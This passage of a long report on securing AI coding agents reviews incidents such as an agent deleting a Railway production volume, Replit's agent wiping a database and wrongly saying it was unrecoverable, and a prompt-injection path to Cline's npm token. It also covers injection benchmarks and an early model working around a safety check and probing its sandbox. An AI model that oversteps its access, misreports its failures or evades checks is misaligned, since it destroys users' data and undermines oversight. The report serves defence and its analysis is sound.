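The longest rule the agent quotes also doesn't quite fit. It forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API (the interface that programs use to give Railway instructions) isn't a git command. Another rule the agent quotes, against guessing, is broad enough to apply. Crane says enforcement belongs in the token system and the API, not in a paragraph that the model is supposed to obey. This is a better lesson than the one a founder might draw from taking the confession at face value, which is to write a stricter rule about deletions. That would only add to the text that had already failed.

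### What Railway recovered and what it changed

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway later restored all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as data-centre failures, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane had good reason to think everything was gone because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups.

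Another customer had less luck eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call and losing a production database. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, Railway's website for managing projects. The employee didn't mention disaster backups. The customer didn't mention an agent, so a person probably made the mistake, which suggests that the API was dangerous for people as well as agents.

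Within a week of the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. In August, meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working, because the volume was still listed afterwards. Railway had queued the deletion and emailed a link to cancel it.

Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. A delay is easier to add to an API, because companies' automated scripts also call the API and can't answer a confirmation email. But a delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, the recovery period ends on Sunday afternoon, when a company of six may have nobody at work.

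The delay also doesn't protect against every kind of data loss. In May, docrocket-mad, a Railway customer, reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a single database command had wiped out a business's bookings, customer details and financial records. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked Railway for the same help. According to the accepted answer, Railway could restore a deleted volume but could not undo a command run inside the database. An agent with a database password that allows writing could cause the same loss, which a read-only account would prevent.

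Backups remain a weak point. Soon after the PocketOS incident, Railway said on its forum that it was separating backups from volumes so that a deletion couldn't remove both (document8n, in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*). But in late October, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that only copies exported elsewhere survive if a volume or project is deleted. The 48-hour period covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones, according to the reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*.

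The guide recommends exporting the database on a schedule and practising a restore into a scratch database. The customer who started the forum thread thought it excessive to set up and monitor a second provider to back up the first. For the invoicing company, though, one daily copy with another provider would be cheap protection. The key to that copy should not be on any laptop that runs an agent. An account-wide token like Crane's might also be able to delete a copy stored in the company's main Railway account.

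Railway's advice on tokens also needs adjusting for companies that use coding agents. Railway recommends account-wide tokens only for personal scripts on a developer's own machine. That was reasonable when only the developer read files there, but PocketOS's agent found its token on such a machine. The founders of the invoicing company should search their laptops for account-wide tokens and cancel any they find.

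Railway also offers a connector for agents. Its fixed set of tools includes redeploying services and applying changes, although Abdelwahab claims that this fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The connector marks destructive actions, but whether the user is asked to confirm them depends on the agent's program. Railway advises keeping the connector away from important environments where possible. By default, the connector uses the developer's own login. An alternative login method lets the user choose which projects the connector can reach, so founders who keep staging in a separate project can exclude production.

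### Replit and SaaStr: one database for testing and live data

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software businesses. He worked without a developer, instructing the agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

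Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only in the conversation. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent therefore already had permission to change the live data whenever it worked on the app, whereas the agent at PocketOS had to look for a key.

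The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that he tried anyway and got it back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described the rollback feature he needed and said it covered database changes. This error is another reason to distrust an agent's account of its own failure, including the claim, reported by both Fortune and SaaStr, that it had "panicked". After a deletion, a founder should check the provider's documentation and contact support before accepting the agent's claim that the data is gone.

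The Stack was sceptical, noting that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" overstated the status of a project he had put together quickly. SaaStr is also not an early-stage startup, although a non-technical founder building a first product could easily have been in Lemkin's position. These doubts affect how serious the loss was more than what caused it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this unacceptable. He had no obvious reason to admit it if it were untrue.

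Masad said Replit had begun rolling out separate development and production databases that weekend. By late 2026, Replit said its agent could not modify the production database and could only read a copy of it. When a user publishes a new version of an app, changes to the database's structure still reach production. Replit first flags any that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for approval.

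This fixed limit would have prevented the deletion Lemkin experienced. A destructive mistake could still get through when someone publishes. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that the change is a rename, Replit drops the column's data. A founder who chose Replit because he isn't a programmer may not understand what he is approving. The limit also covers only the database that Replit manages, so someone who connects the app to an outside database has to restrict the agent's access there separately.

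Some users find the separation inconvenient. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user calls it "a little annoying" during rapid development and asks how to return to the old arrangement. Another suggests pointing the live app at the development database, which would restore the setup under which Lemkin lost his data.

Replit also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted it would enforce a code freeze.

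### Cline: from a bug report to a software release

Cline makes an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, the company set up a second agent to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on its public GitHub page. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that this second agent could run shell commands, so a stranger might use a bug report to trick it into running commands they chose.

The GitHub permissions of Cline's bug-sorting agent only allowed it to read the code, which was already public, and write to bug reports. But the agent shared a build cache, where automated jobs keep files to reuse later, with the job that released new versions of Cline every night. The release job had the credentials for publishing Cline's software, so anyone who took over the agent could get those credentials by tampering with the cache.

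To discover this, Cline would have had to trace the agent's influence through the cache, as Parisel does between agents, and include the release job even though it wasn't an agent. Checking the agent's own permissions would not have revealed it. The simplest prevention would have been to let the bug-sorting agent only add labels. Keeping the release job from using any cache that a less trusted job could change would also have worked.

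Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and tested it on a copy of Cline's project. He reported it privately on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable jobs within half an hour and began replacing its credentials.

Cline publishes its command-line program on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. While replacing an exposed npm token, someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. They could have caught the mistake by trying the old token to see whether npm refused it.

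At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's program. The security company StepSecurity detected it 14 minutes later, according to a report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline had published a corrected version and cancelled the token by 11:23 a.m., about eight hours after the release.

The Hacker News reports StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads during that time. Cline's program normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or an average of about 4,300 every eight hours, so the altered version seems to have spread through ordinary installations and updates. Some downloads were probably automated, so the number of people affected is unknown.

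The altered version installed OpenClaw, the personal agent that Kilo's developer uses, without asking users. It did not start OpenClaw's background service, and Cline reports that it found no stolen user data and no other unauthorised releases. The harm was small because the intruder chose to add legitimate software. The intruder could have used the same token to deliver malicious software to everyone who installed that version.

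Rizwan doesn't say when the intruder obtained the token, and the AI Incident Database lists the culprit as unknown. His account is still valuable because he admits both the ignored report and the botched replacement, both of which reflect badly on Cline.

Cline has since removed its bug-sorting agents and says that any future ones will have no shell access. Jobs that use publishing credentials no longer use the cache. Cline now proves its identity to npm separately for each release instead of using a long-lived token, so there is no permanent key to steal. After revoking a credential, staff now test that it no longer works instead of relying on a management page. When Rizwan wrote, Cline was also setting up a process with deadlines for handling security reports. A company of six could start by making one person responsible for reading such reports.

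### Notion 3.0: a demonstration in a writing tool

Notion, a much larger company, makes software for writing and storing team documents. In September 2025, it released version 3.0, which included agents that could work across a team's pages. The security company CodeIntegrity soon showed that a Notion agent could combine all three parts of the lethal trifecta: it could read a document from an outsider, access private pages, and send information out through its web search.

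This was a researcher's demonstration, not a known theft. A founder could have prevented the leak by turning off web search in any session that reads both private pages and outside documents.

### What the public record leaves out

These cases are not enough to calculate how often agents cause harm. That would require the total number of harmful events and the number of sessions in which agents had similar access. Public reports cover only some of the harmful events, and none of these companies says how many sessions ended without trouble.

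Whether a failure becomes public has little to do with how common such failures are. Crane published his story while trying to get his data back. The customer who lost a database eleven days earlier attracted almost no attention, and that loss is public only because Railway answers many support requests on an open forum. A founder who restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone, particularly while trying to win customers.

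Cases where a protection worked are even harder to find, because when a sandbox refuses a command or a token lacks the necessary permission, the agent reports an error and the work continues. The forum thread about Railway's delayed deletions exists only because the customer mistook the protection for a fault.

Reported incidents may also overrepresent destructive mistakes, because a deleted database can stop a business within minutes, while theft can go unnoticed when customer records are copied and the originals remain. The two deletions described above therefore don't show that destructive mistakes are more common than theft.

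Details also change as people repeat a story. One Railway customer wrote that the PocketOS agent had used Railway's command-line program in Cursor's plan mode, which is meant to prevent changes until the user approves them. Crane's account describes a direct request to the API and doesn't say that plan mode was on. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published, and Railway had a reputation to protect, so their accounts are most reliable where they agree, which includes the stray token, its excessive access and the lack of any delay.

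The table compares the main rules with the four cases. Its judgements about what would have prevented harm are inferences from the published accounts and have not been tested.

| Rule | PocketOS | SaaStr | Cline | Notion 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions against harmful actions | In place, but failed | In place, but failed | Unreliable against an attacker | Unreliable against an attacker |
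| No agent combines untrusted input with sensitive access | No effect, because there was no attacker | No effect, because there was no attacker | Would have helped only if Cline had counted the shared cache as sensitive | Would have prevented the leak |
| The agent cannot reach production data or credentials | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have prevented the deletion | Would have helped only if it covered access through the cache | No effect on documents the agent needs |
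| The agent can take only a few listed actions and has no shell | Too restrictive for most coding | Too restrictive for building an app | Would have prevented the takeover | Would have prevented the leak if the list excluded web search |
| The agent can contact only approved destinations | Would have helped only if the list excluded Railway | Probably no effect | Might have made the attack harder | Would have prevented the leak if it covered web search |
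| The company has a backup that the agent cannot delete | Railway's offsite copy allowed recovery | Replit's rollback allowed recovery | No effect | No effect |
| Staff test that a revoked credential no longer works | No effect | No effect | Would have prevented the February release | No effect |

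## Controlled tests of attacks, approvals and restrictions

Controlled tests can measure a failure rate, which incident reports can't, because researchers choose how many dangerous commands or hidden instructions to put in front of an agent or its user. They also choose the setting, which may have little in common with a busy six-person company. Anthropic paid for two of the best-known tests, both of its own product.

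### People at the approval prompt

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model judges most actions in place of the user. Anthropic relied partly on an experiment with 1,053 people when it made this mode the default. It hired them through a research vendor as paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

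The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the testers' rate is about 12 to 16 per cent, so chance can't explain the gap.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Adding these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

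Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the likely explanation, though part of the drop may reflect who got that far, since people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. The early figure is more worrying, because the usual remedy for fatigue is to ask for approval less often, and testers who had seen few prompts still let about five in six dangerous commands through. Rare prompts may work better if each one names the system at risk and goes to someone who knows that system, but the experiment didn't test this.

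Paid testers had reasons to be careless that founders don't have. Their own data was not at risk, the code was unfamiliar, and many may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A founder knows what the production database is called and what losing it would mean. But founders answer these prompts for months, usually in a hurry, and approve nearly all of them in ordinary use. A founder who can't program may also not recognise a dangerous command, whereas Anthropic describes its participants as professionals. Founders would probably do better than 13.6 per cent on a command that plainly deletes the production database, but perhaps no better on an obscure one.

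The figure for auto mode may also be too favourable. Auto mode compares each action with the user's request, so it can catch a substituted command more easily if the command is unrelated to the task. Real mistakes often happen while the agent is trying to complete the task, as when the agent at PocketOS deleted a volume to fix a login problem.

Anthropic's data from real use weakly support the experiment. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that permit such analysis, and had a model grade the harm in each. A grade of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The evidence is weak partly because users chose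 their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more trivial events in auto mode, its share would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a tougher test during a two-week pilot, inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode against the attacks that had worked, mainly by giving the classifier more information about the code and where it was going. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so auto mode should miss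 fewer attacks in real sessions.

### Ten attempts at an 11 per cent gap

In the experiment, auto mode let 11 per cent of harmful actions through. At that rate, if an agent attempts ten harmful actions and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 69 per cent (1 − 0.89¹⁰, where 0.89¹⁰, about 31 per cent, is the chance that auto mode stops all ten).

The attempts are probably not independent, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake about the same command. In the extreme case, auto mode would always block the same 89 per cent of harmful commands and always allow the other 11 per cent, so trying one command ten times would leave the chance of success at 11 per cent. An attacker who changes the command after each failure, and learns from what the classifier blocked, can raise the chance back to 69 per cent or higher. Claude Code also returns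 to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which further complicates the calculation.

Tests of prompt injection show how far real results depart from the formula. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark that gives attackers repeated attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 per cent with fifteen. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a longer series for an older model. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 from a separate test, in which the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

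| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Chance of a success if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, and by more as the number of attempts grows, presumably because some scenarios resist every attack the testers try. Even so, a hundred attempts against Opus 4.5 raised the success rate from roughly one in twenty to nearly two in three. The formula is a poor way to predict the exact result, but it is useful as a reminder that a low success rate for one attempt is little evidence of safety against a determined attacker.

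The setting mattered as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a tightly restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. A company that reads an injection rate in an announcement needs to know whether the agent was editing code or clicking through web pages.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The strongest evidence that models can now resist injection comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused harm that the user couldn't undo, such as leaked private data or a fraudulent payment. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

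Each model faced 720 attempts, ten for each scenario, so the three Claude models together faced 2,160. Anthropic's wording is slightly unclear about whether the three models shared 720 attempts, but the published percentages rule that out. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate of 19.03 per cent in one mode matches 137 attacks out of 720, and no whole number out of 240 would give that rate. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages in the same way.

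| Model and mode | Successful attacks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0 | 2,160 |
| Claude models, permission checks bypassed | 2 | 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 42 | 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 137 | 720 |

The second row shows that the Claude models resisted all but about two attacks even with every permission check switched off. Nearly all the resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves. The difference between two successful attacks and none could easily be luck, so the test can't show how much auto mode adds.

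Other tests suggest that the safeguards do help when an agent uses a browser. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the document describing its safety tests, gives a success rate of 3.70 per cent for browser attacks on the model without safeguards. The Decoder reports that the rate fell to zero across 129 scenarios, but only with protections such as auto mode turned on.

Anthropic paid for the comparison with OpenAI's model, so the results call for caution. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which excluded both companies' built-in browser protections from the test. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review, Codex's equivalent of auto mode, shortly before Anthropic published.

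If each attack succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/n. With no successes in 720 independent trials, the bound is about 0.4 per cent. But ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, because a model that recognises an attack once will usually recognise it again. If the repeats add no information, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the bound rises to about 4 per cent. The right bound for each model probably lies between these two figures.

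Even at the lower bound, where each email has a 0.4 per cent chance of working, an attacker who sends an agent 300 emails would succeed at least once about 70 per cent of the time, if the attempts were independent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the success rate per email would have to be under about 0.017 per cent, or one in 5,900. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 17,500 independent attacks with no successes. Trajectory Labs' test of 72 scenarios is too small to rule out a rate of 0.4 per cent, though its result doesn't show that the true rate is near that figure.

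These bounds also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the published comparison, so they were not tuned to any of the models compared. That makes the comparison fair, but a real attacker can buy a subscription and tune attacks against the current model. Researchers have broken earlier published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

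### Attacks the evaluation left out

After the results came out, an Anthropic employee joked that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison was not persuaded, though he accepts that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve everything and says he would love the claim about injection to be true. He had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026 and hopes to be wrong. But he pointed out that auto mode let through 11 per cent of dangerous commands and might not recognise some attacks. For example, a software package could include ordinary-looking instructions for running its tests that make the agent fetch a second, malicious package.

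Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a related attack in which Claude Code ran harmful code. He claimed a success rate of 80 per cent. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt, according to Willison (2026).

The rate comes from very few runs. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that one variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Four successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 99 per cent, and Rehberger warned that his samples were small. The exact rate hardly matters to a founder, because one working attack shows that the zero doesn't hold for every attack. Crosley says each step in the attack looks reasonable by itself, which is a problem for a classifier that judges actions one at a time.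 Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and described auto mode as a convenience feature.

Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model was misled about what its environment contained and never followed an instruction hidden on a web page. Rehberger's attack therefore doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but it shows that a company can stop injection and still lose its keys because of hostile material from outside.

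Attackers can also give an agent false data instead of commands. *Agent Data Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which ordinary instruction injection worked in at most 0.7 per cent of cases. The researchers then examined false-data attacks. At the invoicing company, a stranger might write an email in which one line looks like a database record marking an invoice as paid. The attack would work if the writing agent treated that line as a real record, even if it followed no instructions from the email.

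*IssueTrojanBench*, described in Vaughan (2026), tests what happens when a user asks an agent to act on a GitHub issue in which a stranger has made a malicious request. Singh, Yang and Chen found that 66.5 per cent of these requests got past every protection across Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. For Codex Desktop alone, the figure was 79.2 per cent. None of the refusals came from the protections built into the agent programs.

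The most likely reason for the gap between 66.5 per cent and zero in 720 is that the two tests require the model to notice different things. A hidden instruction to forward someone's files departs from what the user wanted, and models have become good at spotting that. When an engineer tells an agent to resolve an issue, the text of the issue defines the task, so a malicious change may look like one more requirement. The invoicing company's coding agent encounters strangers' text in this second way, so the less famous test, in which the agent resolves issues, is more relevant to it.

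### What restrictions cost

Restrictions have drawbacks, so a company can't simply adopt them all and ignore the dispute about models. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of these drawbacks. Accomplish AI, the researchers' employer, paid for the study. The researchers ran 12 coding agents, each combining a particular model with a particular program, on the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Every agent tried every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 scored runs.

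Under the open policy, the agent had full administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a writable disk. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strict policy also limited network access to 205 domains plus the agent vendor's own service, and made the disk read-only outside a few working folders. The operating system enforced the limits. Nobody told the agents about them, so the agents discovered them when a command failed.

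Every agent succeeded less often and cost more to run under the strict policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21 per cent. The policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. The results across all agents on the other 82 tasks were as follows.

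| Policy | Tasks solved | Ran out of time | Finished with a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost, and the network and disk limits together account for the other 1.8. This is encouraging for a startup, because a coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs without administrator rights already, so the company already bears most of the loss. The network limit also does the most to prevent data theft.

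The strict policy affected some tasks much more than others. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the policy, the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent. On the other 32 solvable tasks, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent, and the average cost rose to about 2.6 times the original. Agents hardly ever gave up when the policy blocked them. They looked for another way to do the task, often by building a missing tool from scratch. Davidovich and colleagues examined two tasks in detail and found that the typical cost of a run about tripled on both, even though the agent succeeded as often as before on one of them.

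A founder can apply this finding before buying anything by checking whether the company's test suite and build scripts run inside the sandbox without errors. If they do, the agent will probably lose little by working there. If they fail, installing the missing tools in advance saves the company from paying for the agent to rebuild them in session after session.

The study measured how much restrictions hindered the agents' work but didn't test whether they stopped any attack. Its list of 205 permitted domains, adapted from the default for Claude Code's cloud sessions, is generous, so a founder who permits only six destinations should expect more failures. The tasks also involve a lot of compiling and installing software, so the results may overstate the disruption for a company that mostly edits an existing web application.

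The study also did not test a separation rule, since it didn't deny any agent access to private data or strangers' text. Davidovich and colleagues cite an earlier design that comes closer. CaMeL, which its developers published in 2025 as a defence against injection, enforces a fixed security policy on what an agent may do. It solved several percentage points fewer tasks and used 2.8 times as many tokens. For the writing agent at the invoicing company, nearly tripling the cost of each reply might be trivial, but failing to answer several more customers in every hundred might matter.

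### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

Restrictions would matter less if agents used only as much power as a task needs. ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 invented scenarios, tests whether they do. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. Three of its tools make the change through the normal personnel system, with checks and notifications. Three more force the change, for example by writing directly to the database. Any of the six can complete the task, but the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a notice that the system is down for maintenance.

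*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports that six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30 per cent of the scenarios, none of which involved an attacker. The agents did this more often after an error. The pattern resembles the start of the PocketOS deletion.

One possible explanation is that the agent doesn't know which tool is more powerful. To test this, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They labelled each tool as read, write or administer and gave it a cost from 1 to 10. In separate runs, they told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool, showed it the labels, or did both. As a control, they tried labels of the same length that gave only the tool's response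 time.

In the model that improved most, the labels halved premature use of powerful tools, a drop of 19.3 percentage points. The response times had no such effect, so the agents were reacting to the content of the labels and not just to extra text. But on most models the labels mainly delayed the problem. The agent tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked.

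Combining the labels with the instruction worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios that the agent completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent. That is a large gain for a few lines of text, but almost half the scenarios still had no safe completion. Parkinson and colleagues recommend the labels as an easy addition to enforced limits. Some of the models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were no longer their developers' latest, so current ones may choose better. A founder can also leave out the powerful tools. If the invoicing company's agent has no tool that writes directly to the database, it can't respond to an error by using one.

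### Do better models weaken the case for separation?

The test results weaken part of the case for the pair ban. In arguing against filters, Willison assumed that even the best would miss one attack in a hundred, and the leading models now do better than that in several tests. Schneier still considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but says that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A founder using a current leading model could reasonably let a coding agent read public documentation alongside the company's ordinary source code, provided the agent can't reach any keys. The pair ban forbids this if source code counts as sensitive, which now looks too strict for that job.

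Resistance to attacks varies by model, however, and small companies change models often. With fifteen attempts, attacks in Gray Swan's test succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 43.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest agent to run in *Permission Denied*. A startup that switches to save money could lose most of its protection without changing a security setting. Buying a more powerful model doesn't guarantee resistance either. In the browser test without safeguards, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 0.93 per cent against Sonnet 5 and 29.7 per cent against the more powerful Mythos 5. Access restrictions don't depend on the model, so a read-only database account still blocks writes after a startup switches models.

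Better resistance to injection also hasn't brought equal progress against an agent's own overreach. The success rate of those browser attacks fell from 31.5 per cent with Opus 4.8 to 3.70 per cent with Opus 5, but the newer model ignored explicit constraints about as often as the older one. Anthropic says that less than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored inside the company involved attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions. In one case, after a model-based check wrongly blocked a code change, an early version of Opus 5 ran its own copy of the check to find out what had triggered it and work around that. The same version also tried to reach the web from inside a sandbox, using a trick that had worked in some training environments. The request failed because the sandbox didn't have the flaw that the trick exploited.

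Separation is still worth its drawbacks for production keys and customer records. The tests that favour relaxing it leave out malicious requests that arrive as the agent's own task, which is how strangers' text reaches the invoicing company's coding agent. The company can remove the production key from those sessions without making bugs harder to fix in staging.

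## How the rules are kept up, and how often they are followed

The invoicing company could fix its three agents in a few days. Keeping them fixed is harder, because people keep wanting the agents to do more, and each new tool, key or saved approval can accidentally undo a restriction. Anthropic has called the sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

Written routines from small firms are scarce. Cogent's procedure for adding a domain to its allowlist is one of the few from a young company. Trail of Bits has a handbook of approved tools, but it is a much larger company. The routine below is mostly ordinary security practice scaled down for a team of six, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

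### One owner and one list

One person, usually a technical founder, should own the rules. The owner keeps a list of the company's agents, decides on requests for new access and runs a short check each month. A second person should know how to do the job and should approve any exception the owner wants for themselves.

The list needs a row for each agent, or for each kind of session if one agent works under different limits. After its fixes, the invoicing company's list might look like this:

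| Agent | Outsiders' text (U) | Sensitive access (S) | Outbound channel (E) | What it can change (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-sorting agent | Public bug reports | None | None beyond a fixed list of labels | Labels |
| Writing agent | Support emails | Invoices, read-only | None, because an employee sends each reply | Drafts |
| Coding agent, engineers' own tasks | None | Staging | Approved destinations | Code, after review |
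| Coding agent, strangers' bug reports | The report | None, if code without keys doesn't count | Approved destinations | Code, after review |

Each row should also name the agent's key, the person who created it and the date it expires. The entries have to describe everything the agent can do, which is often more than anyone asks of it. For example, an agent whose connector offers twenty tools has access to all twenty, even if the company uses only one.

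The list belongs in the same git repository as the agents' settings. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with agents, recommends keeping Claude Code's instruction file there and reviewing changes to it like code. Anthropic's *How we approach security* recommends the same for approved permission settings. The playbook is written for larger organisations, but this part takes a small firm almost no effort.

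The playbook also treats the chain of commits as an audit trail of who asked for a change, what the agent produced and who approved it. This works only if it is clear which commits came from an agent. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, used AI models to label the rules that popular public projects give their agents, and found that about 7 per cent of the files with rules on commit messages forbid crediting the AI, twice the share that require it. A company that wants the audit trail should give the agent its own account and require commit messages to credit the AI.

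### One added connector

Suppose customers keep asking the invoicing company whether anyone has fixed their bug. An employee connects the writing agent to GitHub with her own login so it can look up the answer. She only wants the agent to read the public bug page, but the connector also lets it post comments there.

A stranger's email could now make the agent look up another customer's invoices and post them in a public comment, even though nobody has changed the agent's database account or given it permission to send email. The employee who approves each reply would not see the comment before it is posted.

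A reviewer could catch this before anyone adds the connector by listing every tool it offers and filling in the agent's row again. The outbound entry would change from "none" to "public comments", and the row would have U, S and E together. The owner could then give the agent a separate account with a token that can only read the public page.

If the employee skips the review, the owner should find the connector in the monthly check, though perhaps weeks late. This check compares the list with the connectors and tools that are switched on. The owner could find the connector sooner with an alert that goes off whenever an agent calls a tool missing from its row. A review of old keys probably wouldn't help, because the employee's login is valid and she still works there.

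The monthly check has to cover individual tools because a provider can add tools to a connector after the company has approved it. A vendor can also change a default, as Anthropic did when it let auto mode push code to the main branch.

### Exceptions and saved approvals

An engineer will sometimes need more access than the rules allow, for example to change the structure of the production database. The owner should record who has the access, why, and when it ends. A credential that expires that evening is better still, because nobody has to remember to cancel it.

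Approvals saved in Claude Code are exceptions that do not expire. Anthropic explains that in Manual mode, a user can approve an action once or allow it from then on. The second choice adds a rule to a settings file in the project folder, where it stays until someone deletes it.

Anthropic recommends auditing these permissions regularly with the `/permissions` command. A busy team could delete everyone's personal settings file each month and let people reapprove whatever they still need. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores saved rules broad enough to let any code run, such as permission for every Python command. But Anthropic says the rules stay in the file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

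### Keys, logs and backups

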